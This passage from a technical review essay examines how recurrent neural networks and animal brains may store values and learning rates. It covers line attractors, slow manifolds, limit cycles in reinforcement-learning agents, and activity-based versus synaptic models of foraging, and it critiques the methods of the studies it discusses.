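However, the correlation alone is weak evidence for integration, because the equation has separate updates for each trial position and could predict changes in x even if outcomes had no effect. For example, if x rose by 1 on each of the five trials before the switch and fell by 1 on each of the five after it, whatever the outcomes, R₊ and R₋ would be equal and the equation would still predict the rise and fall perfectly. The better evidence for integration is that R₊ and R₋ usually had opposite signs.

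Around the switch in behaviour, the outcome of a trial did not determine whether activity rose or fell. Activity rose into the switch trial even after a reward, and fell after that trial whatever the outcome. In the reviews published with *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer suspected that the analysis almost guaranteed this pattern, because it aligns trials to the change in behaviour instead of the change in the odds. Random fluctuations aligned to their peaks also rise and then fall. Kim and colleagues kept the alignment because Bartolo and Averbeck had shown that prefrontal activity predicts when the animal will switch.

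### Still at first, then moving

The integration equation relates the same moment on successive trials, so it does not describe how activity changes within a trial. In the monkeys, the reversal activity hardly changed before and during fixation. When the options appeared, it began to change rapidly and fluctuate sharply, and then it drifted slowly until the reward. A state resting on a line attractor would have stayed still until the outcome, because no new evidence about the reversal arrives before then.

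To test stability, Kim and colleagues divided the trial into short stretches, subtracted the average activity within each stretch, and fitted

z(t+1) = az(t)

to what remained. The "contraction factor" a resembles an eigenvalue: below 1, deviations shrink, and above 1 they grow. It was below 1 before fixation, close to 1 around fixation, and above 1 when the options appeared. The researchers conclude that the activity starts each trial at a stable point and loses its stability as the monkey acts.

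The first part of that conclusion needs some caution because neighbouring spike counts shared most of their data. The counts came from 300-millisecond windows that moved forward 20 milliseconds at a time, so each window overlapped the next by 280 milliseconds. Even if the neurons fired at random around a constant rate, successive counts would have a correlation of about 0.93, and the fit would give a factor below 1. A stable point on each trial also does not establish a line attractor, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the starting points of different trials together form a line.

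The networks, whose activity is known exactly, behaved similarly only when training also required them to hold their output at zero before the choice. Without this requirement, their reversal activity moved more before the choice as well. So a network does not need a still period to remember the outcomes, though the task can require one.

The movement during the trial did not destroy the stored information. The researchers trained a regression model to predict the monkeys' reversal activity up to the time of reward from a short stretch of it at the start of fixation. On blocks left out of training, the average error was 13% of the size of the movement. On 86% of test trials, the model was more accurate than one trained on starting points shuffled between trials of the same block, so the starting level carries through the trial.

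The average path on the next trial lay above the previous one throughout after a failure, and below it after a reward. Kim and colleagues call such paths separable. A downstream circuit could distinguish a higher reversal probability from a lower one at any moment if it also had information about how far the trial had progressed. These paths are averages over many trials, so single trials may overlap much more.

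### Pushing a network towards a switch

The researchers then tested whether activity along the reversal axis affects the networks' choices. While the cue to choose was on, they added a 50-millisecond input along the axis, in the opposite direction, or in a random direction. Pushing the state towards lower reversal probability delayed the switch, most strongly on the trial where the network would otherwise have switched. Pushing it towards higher reversal probability on earlier trials made the network switch sooner. Stronger pushes had larger effects, and pushes in random directions had much smaller ones.

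The downward push clearly increased activity along the choice axis, in favour of the old option, but the upward push did not substantially decrease it. Kim and colleagues could not repeat the experiment in the monkeys, so they used natural variation between blocks. On the trial before the switch, blocks with more reversal activity than average tended to have less choice activity. This is consistent with the networks but does not show a causal link between reversal activity and choice activity in the brain.

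### The objection to the axis

*eLife* judged the findings of *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* valuable but the evidence "incomplete", because of the methods used to train the networks and analyse their dynamics. The most important objection for the study of learning rates was that an axis found by regression need not be the one along which the network computes. The reviewer who raised it recommended working from the network's own update, for example from its Jacobians with respect to the input and the state.

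Two units are enough to show the difference. Let unit a store a running total of its input u, and let unit b copy the total at three times the size and send nothing back:

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t), b(t+1) = 3a(t).

Regressing the units' activity on the stored total gives coefficients of 1 for unit a and 3 for unit b, so the regression axis points mostly towards b. The selection vector, which comes from the Jacobian, is (1, 0). A push of length 1 to a changes the stored total by 1, while the same push to b has no lasting effect. A push of length 1 along the regression axis changes the total by 0.32. An experimenter who tested only that axis would find an effect on the network's memory and could wrongly attribute it to b, which only copies a. The perturbation experiment therefore shows that the reversal axis overlaps with directions that matter for the choice, but it does not answer the objection.

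Kim and colleagues replied that their method is only one way to interpret the data and left others to future work. This is reasonable for the monkeys, whose update rule nobody knows, but less satisfactory for the networks, because the researchers had all the weights and could have computed the Jacobians.

They did revise their main claim, which had presented separable paths as an alternative to a line attractor. The same reviewer pointed out that a curved line attractor with faster movement on top of it would explain the results equally well. The authors then added the analyses of the start of the trial and now propose an extended line attractor, in which the resting state at the start of each trial gives rise to the movement that follows. Another reviewer asked whether the networks trained without a still period instead had a cylinder-shaped attractor, with activity circling it once per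 trial and rewards pushing the activity along its length. The published analyses do not distinguish between these shapes.

### A learning rate from one trial to the next

A learning rate does not require the state to stand still within a trial. Let h(k) be the hidden state at the start of trial k and o(k) the choice and outcome on that trial. Running the network through the whole trial gives a map

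h(k+1) = G(h(k), o(k)).

G combines all the small updates within the trial. If the network returns to the same state at the start of every trial, that state is a fixed point of G, however far the activity moves in between. The eigenvalues of G's Jacobian at that point determine how much of a displacement remains after one trial.

Suppose a stored value Q follows a delta rule with α = 0.2, and the activity along some axis equals Q at the start of a trial and 2Q + 3 when the options appear. If Q is 0.5, the activity when the options appear is 4. A reward raises Q to 0.6, so the activity at the same point in the next trial is 4.2. With endless rewards, it would approach a fixed point of 5. One reward has therefore moved the activity a fifth of the way from 4 to 5, which makes the effective learning rate 0.2, the same as at the start of the trial.

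The example also shows why a contraction factor from one part of the trial is not a learning rate. A difference between two stored values doubles by the time the options appear. After identical outcomes, it must shrink to 0.4 of that size by the start of the next trial. The fraction that remains after the whole trial is the product of the two factors, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

As in Hattori and colleagues' networks, the learning rate could depend on the length of the trial, because the monkeys' fixation period varied between 400 and 800 milliseconds. This variation matters much less when the state is at rest at the start of the trial.

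The integration equation does not give this learning rate, because its position-specific updates can hide a leak. For example, a delta rule with α = 0.2 that moves x towards 1 after a failure adds 0.16 when x is 0.2 but only 0.04 when x is 0.8. Averaging by trial position would turn this into an R₋ that shrinks as the switch approaches. Regressing x(k+1) on x(k) across blocks, for a single trial position and outcome, could separate a leak from updates that depend on trial position. One minus the slope would estimate the learning rate, although noise in the recordings would flatten the slope and make forgetting look too fast.

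### Oscillation under a constant input

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the inputs changed as the activity moved within a trial. In some networks, the activity keeps moving even when the input is constant. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of 250 units on a simple decision task and on a context-dependent one like Mante and colleagues'. Some networks learned from reward and others from correct answers, and training stopped at 95% accuracy. They then froze the weights, held the stimulus on for much longer than a normal trial and watched where the activity settled.

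The networks trained on correct answers nearly always settled at a fixed point. Those trained on reward often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the stimulus was weak, though they still stored the final decision in one of two fixed points. The units' activity could not fall below zero but was otherwise linear, so the Jacobian changed only when the set of active units changed. Kononov and colleagues classified a state as a stable fixed point if the largest eigenvalue magnitude was below 1, and as oscillating if a pair of complex eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1.

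Starting training from a wider range of random weights made oscillation much more common in the reward-trained networks but hardly changed the others. The dynamics therefore depend on both the training signal and the initial weights. The researchers think that the oscillations help with ambiguous evidence, but they did not test this by disrupting them. Because the stimulus was long, it is also unclear how much of the oscillation develops within a trial of normal length.

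Reward shaped these networks' weights, but the task did not require them to learn from reward once the weights were frozen. The results therefore do not show that value estimates oscillate. A single learning rate would describe oscillating estimates badly. Suppose a reward displaces the network's state, and on every trial this displacement is multiplied by 0.9 and rotates by 30°. Along the original direction, the reward's effect is zero after three trials and −0.53 times its initial size after six, so a reward from six trials ago would lower the estimated value of the option that produced it.

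### Loops through a maze

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies agents that repeat the same maze or video-game level many times and keep their hidden state between attempts. Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced nearly the same closed loop on every attempt. Such loops appeared in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and a newer architecture called Mamba, and with two very different training methods.

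They tested stability by starting two copies of an agent in slightly different states and tracking the gap between them. At each step they took the logarithm of the factor by which the gap grew or shrank, then averaged these values. The average was mostly negative in trained networks, so the copies converged, and positive in random ones. A loop that attracts nearby states is called a limit cycle. In two of the games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, some disturbed agents took much longer to return, perhaps because moving opponents made each attempt different.

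The paper's mathematical argument uses the same kind of map as G, applied once per attempt. If every step multiplies the gap between two states by at most λ, where λ is below 1, an attempt of T steps multiplies it by at most λᵀ. Under a repeating input, the map then has exactly one fixed point in the region where this holds. A state that starts there moves through a full loop during the attempt and returns to it. With λ = 0.99 and 50 steps, at most 61% of a displacement survives an attempt. If that displacement stored a value, the agent would forget at least 39% of it each time.

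An agent can still remember its maze because the shrinking holds only within limited regions, and different regions can contain different loops. The researchers started a network from 100,000 random states and replayed the same recorded series of observations each time. The network settled into many different loops, most of which produced the wrong actions and so could not have persisted in the real maze.

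Similar routes had similar loops. In one set of maze agents, the distances between routes and the distances between the centres of their loops had a correlation of 0.95. Such a family of loops could in principle store a graded quantity, much like the cylinder that the reviewer suggested for reversal learning. But a value has to change a little after each outcome, and the researchers did not test whether an outcome can move an agent from one loop to its neighbour. In the maze task, the agent's only input was the small patch of cells around it, so it received no reward signal. The researchers described agents that had finished adapting, and left for future work the question of how rewards drive the hidden state towards a loop.

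## Values held in activity or in synapses

An agent with frozen weights has to keep its values in its activity. An animal could instead keep them in its synaptic strengths, if these can change after every outcome. Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, built a model of each kind for the same task and looked for experiments that could distinguish them. They designed both models by hand, so one can find the learning rate in the equations.

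In the task, an animal or model repeatedly chooses between two options whose reward probabilities change from block to block. As in Hattori and colleagues' experiment, an uncollected reward stays available at its option. Three seconds pass between simulated trials, and a median of 5.8 seconds passed between trials with real mice, so the values have to last much longer than a single neuron can hold its activity. In both models, a valuation network holds one value for each action, and a second network uses these values to choose an action.

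### Where the learning rate sits

The integrator keeps its values in activity. The researchers started from a random recurrent network and adjusted its weights so that activity persists along two directions, one for each action. If m is the position along one of these line attractors, then

dm/dt = −εm + input,

where ε is a leak that is zero in the ideal case. After an outcome r, the network receives a 100-millisecond input of strength A(r − q) along the chosen action's line. Here q is the value read out from m and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

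The input moves m by c(r − q), where c is A times the duration of the input. The learning rate is c multiplied by the slope of q against m. If an error of 1 moves m by 0.03, and q rises linearly from 0 to 1 as m covers a distance of 0.1, the learning rate is 0.3. The strength A belongs to the pathway that delivers the error, so the learning rate does not depend on the valuation network's recurrent weights, which only keep the eigenvalue along the line at 1 between outcomes. When an outcome arrives, the error signal feeds −q back into the network, which lowers the eigenvalue for that trial to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

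The synaptic model has one population of neurons for each action. Let x be a population's activity and w the strength of its connections to itself. Leaving out some weak inhibition that the two populations share,

τ dx/dt = −x + wx + I,

with τ = 10 milliseconds and a constant input I = 0.1. The activity settles at x = I/(1 − w), which is 0.2 for w = 0.5 and 0.5 for w = 0.8. The model uses this level as the action's value. The network has a single stable fixed point, and an outcome moves it by changing the chosen population's weight:

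w ← w + 0.12(r − x).

The constant 0.12 is the learning rate for the weight w, not for the value x. If x is 0.5, a reward raises w from 0.8 to 0.86 and x to 0.71, so the effective learning rate for the value is 0.43. If x is 0.2, a reward raises w from 0.5 to 0.596 but x only to 0.25, so the effective rate is 0.06.

The eigenvalues of the activity do not give the learning rate of this model. At a value of 0.5, a disturbance fades with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, so it is gone by the next trial, and the formula α = 1 − λ would give a learning rate of 1 per trial. The slow directions appear only when the state of the system includes the two weights. Each weight keeps its value until its action is next chosen, as m does in the integrator.

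### Why choices do not separate the models

Both models divided their choices between the options roughly in proportion to the available rewards. Their values closely followed those of Q-learning, which applies the delta rule to action values. When Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted simplified versions to mouse choices, both did about as well as standard behavioural models.

This is expected, because choices depend on how the stored numbers change, not on what stores them. The two models' learning rates may vary with value in different ways, and a phase portrait might show that. But the difference would come from details such as how the integrator rescales m, which a modeller could change while keeping the values in activity.

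Recordings of activity between trials are also consistent with both models. Neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex stay active for seconds at levels that follow the value of an action. The integrator reproduces this because its activity is the memory, and the synaptic model does so because its stored weights continually produce the activity. Decoding value from persistent activity therefore does not show that the activity stores the value.

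### Pushing the activity between trials

Briefly perturbing the valuation network's activity between trials should distinguish the models. In the integrator, a shift along the line attractor persists and should change the animal's next choices. In the synaptic model, activity returns to its earlier level because the weights have not changed.

The effect of a push on the integrator depends on its direction. In the simulations, pushes in random directions had to be about three to five times stronger than pushes along the line to have a comparable effect. The same was true of uniform pushes to every neuron, which resemble ordinary stimulation with light. These ratios may not carry over to a real brain area. In a linear network of N neurons, a random push typically has only 1/√N of the effect of an aligned push of the same length, so the difference could be much larger in a big population. But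 an experimenter would not need to reach every neuron, since stimulating the 10% of neurons that encoded an action's value most strongly produced 83% of the change in value.

A rebound is therefore informative only if the push was well aligned with the line attractor. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* shows this problem in recordings from the habenula, a small brain region involved in reward and aversion. A network model fitted to one type of habenula neuron had a line attractor along which rewards accumulated. Briefly stimulating these neurons, without controlling the direction of the push, left almost no lasting change, while rewards on other trials continued to move the baseline. An integrator predicts this result for an unaligned push, but the synaptic model predicts it for any push. The researchers mention that changes in synapses or neuronal excitability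 might explain the reward memory without a line attractor.

Experimenters can also target perturbations more precisely. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are active when a mouse fights or watches a fight. They fitted a dynamical model to the activity, selected the five neurons that contributed most to its slow direction, and stimulated them with two-second pulses of light. Activity along the slow direction rose with successive pulses, levelled off after the third, and did not return to its starting level in the 20 seconds between pulses. Stimulating five neurons that contributed to a fast direction had only a brief effect. If the researchers had already moved the state along the line, it returned to its new position after this fast-direction stimulation. These neurons seem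 to encode an aggressive state rather than the value of an action, but a similar experiment in a value-coding area would directly test the integrator hypothesis.

Evidence from the mouse orbitofrontal cortex is mixed, since blocking plasticity spared trained performance, but mice largely recovered their use of reward history after a period of silencing.

Another test needs only recordings. In the synaptic model, a random fluctuation in activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). Since x = I/(1 − w), this time constant equals τx/I, or 100 milliseconds times the value. Fluctuations should last 20 milliseconds at a value of 0.2 and 50 milliseconds at a value of 0.5. In the integrator, their duration does not depend on value. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues point to monkey recordings in which the timescale did depend on value, as the synaptic model predicts. This evidence is weaker because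 their integrator is almost linear. In a strongly nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes with the state, so the timescale of fluctuations could also change with value.

### Sending the error to the right action

Both models must combine the prediction error with the choice, because a reward for going left should raise only the value of going left. The synaptic model combines them at the synapses. The choice network sends feedback that briefly raises the activity of the chosen population, and a synapse changes only if this raised activity coincides with the error signal. A single error signal can therefore go to the whole network.

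A linear integrator cannot use such a signal, because an input that was the same after either choice would push the two values in the same way each time. The error must therefore arrive through different inputs for different actions, and each input must overlap with the selection vector of the line that holds that action's value. Feedback about the choice, which the synaptic model needs for learning, would disturb the integrator's values unless it were weak or roughly perpendicular to both selection vectors. Blocking this feedback should therefore stop learning in the synaptic model but leave the integrator unaffected.

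Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues knew of no evidence that dopamine neurons, the best-known carriers of prediction errors, send separate, suitably aligned errors for different actions. This is one of their main reasons for preferring the synaptic model. Later work casts some doubt on the idea of a single global signal. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review, dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different activity patterns, many of which do not look like reward prediction errors. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* discusses a model in which different dopamine neurons compute errors from different features of a situation. If actions were among these features, the errors would be partly specific to actions. Neither the varied activity patterns nor this model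 shows that the errors are aligned with directions that store value.

The integrator also has to send its errors differently when the task has more structure. If one option improves whenever the other gets worse, each outcome should move the two values in opposite directions. The integrator can do this with opposed lines, like those of some people in the Horizon task, or with two error inputs of opposite sign. In the synaptic model, stronger shared inhibition is enough. With one set of published parameters, increasing only the second population's weight from 0.62 to 0.95 raises that population's activity from 0.08 to 0.28 and lowers the first population's from 0.23 to 0.11.

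The integrator needs separate error signals because it is linear, not because it stores values in activity. The dynamics model in *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* (2022) also holds values in activity, but its choice network receives a single prediction error for both actions, along with the last action. The network consists of LSTM units with frozen weights. After training, the main direction of its activity depended most strongly on the product of choice and error, so the gates evidently let the network route the error itself. The influence of this product faded over about three trials. If it fell to 37% in that time, the effective learning rate was about 0.28 per trial. An LSTM unit is not a model of a single neuron, so how a brain circuit would form the product remains an open question.

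The same study compared this network with a model based on plasticity. The mice chose between a lever that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 10% of the time. Cortical neurons projecting to the nucleus accumbens fired in sequences that still encoded the choice when the reward arrived. In the plasticity model, these neurons' synapses changed in proportion to the prediction error and to a fading record of the neurons' recent activity. The learning rate in this rule was 0.009, but the value moved by a different fraction of the error because many synapses changed at once. The model earned rewards on 47.2% of trials, and the mice on 47.6%.

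The researchers then tested a prediction of both models by stimulating the cortical neurons on a tenth of trials. As predicted, the outcome of a stimulated trial had less influence on the mice's later choices, and the choice on that trial did not change. The result supported both models because the stimulation disrupted the calculation of the prediction error, which happens before the value is stored in both. Distinguishing the models would require perturbing the stored value directly.

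### The fine-tuning problem

The other main reason for preferring the synaptic model is that a line attractor needs precisely set weights. If the leak ε is not exactly zero, the stored value drifts over a time proportional to 1/ε. To keep 90% of a value for three seconds, ε must be below 0.035 per second. If a neuron's activity would otherwise decay with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the recurrent input has to cancel this decay to within about 0.35%. If the recurrent input is slightly too strong, the value grows instead. The more values a network stores, the more likely at least one of them is to drift noticeably. Noise in the input also causes drift, even if the weights are perfect.

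Synapses fluctuate all the time, so this looks like a serious objection to any line attractor in the brain. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, accept that almost any change to the weights destroys the line of fixed points, but show that the memory can survive. One of their examples has two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊,

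where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If w = 1, every non-negative pair of activities that sums to 1 is a fixed point, and the difference between the units can store a value. If w = 0.99, there is only one fixed point, where the units are equal. If w = 1.01, there are two stable fixed points, with one unit active at each, and a saddle between them.

These three arrangements of fixed points are different, but over a short time they behave almost identically. While both units are active, their difference changes at a rate of w − 1, and their sum settles at a rate of about 2. After ten units of time, a stored difference of 0.4 is still 0.4 if w = 1, but becomes 0.36 if w = 0.99 and 0.44 if w = 1.01. Even when w is slightly off 1, the state returns quickly to a line after a disturbance and then moves slowly along it.

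Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about dynamical systems with fast and slow directions to show that this outcome is general. It holds if the continuous attractor is bounded, the dynamics are sufficiently smooth, nearby states approach the attractor quickly, and the change to the dynamics is small. A slow manifold then remains near the original attractor. This is a line or surface that still attracts states and along which they move slowly. The average memory error after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. If the stored value never drifts faster than 0.01 per second, the average error after six seconds is at most 0.06.

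A bandit player can tolerate some drift because new outcomes keep correcting its estimates. Suppose a value follows the delta rule with α = 0.2 and also loses 3% between trials. Old outcomes then fade by 22.4% per trial instead of 20%, and under constant reward the value settles at 0.87 instead of 1. An experimenter who fitted a learning rate to the choices might not notice such small changes. The value of an action the animal has stopped choosing is more vulnerable because no new outcomes correct it.

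Biological line attractors seem to leak. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reports a "leaky" approximation to a line attractor, which decays slowly, in the region that Vinograd and colleagues later stimulated. The fine-tuning objection therefore rules out a perfect line attractor, which an animal does not need. It would still be a problem for an integrator if synaptic fluctuations in a value-coding area made its activity drift quickly compared with the time between outcomes.

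The synaptic model has a milder version of the same problem. In its simulations, random changes to individual synapses hardly affected the average activity of a population of 200 neurons because they cancelled out. But a change shared by all the synapses would shift the value. For example, raising the average weight w from 0.9 to 0.91 would raise the value from 1 to 1.11. This error would grow over time only if the weight kept drifting, which is an advantage over the integrator. However, the main simulations also assumed that the weights do not fade at all between trials, so the synapses would need some mechanism to hold them steady.

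### What carries over to artificial agents

Some of these objections apply only to brains. The weights of a frozen artificial network do not fluctuate, so any leak stays as training set it. Noise accumulates in the stored values only if the designers add it, as Findling and Wyart did. The anatomy of dopamine neurons also doesn't matter, because the program sends the last action and reward directly to the network, which can learn to combine them.

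Training does not produce a perfect line attractor either. Ságodi and colleagues trained ungated networks, GRUs and LSTMs to remember an angle, which in one task was a heading they had to update as it turned. The networks developed slow manifolds, most often rings of separate stable fixed points with saddles between them. Those trained on the heading task typically remembered the angle well for 256 steps, the length of their training trials. After that, the state drifted towards the nearest stable point. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors later, depending on how many stable points they had. Some architectures come closer to the ideal. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum drift speeds of only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in networks that scale each unit's activity by the activity of the population.

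A bandit agent could have the same weakness. If its values lie on a slow manifold, they may stay accurate over the delays used in training but drift towards a few fixed levels over longer ones. Its effective learning rate would then depend on the time between trials, as it could in Hattori and colleagues' networks. Researchers could check this by inserting blank steps between an outcome and the next choice and measuring how far the agent's preference moves.
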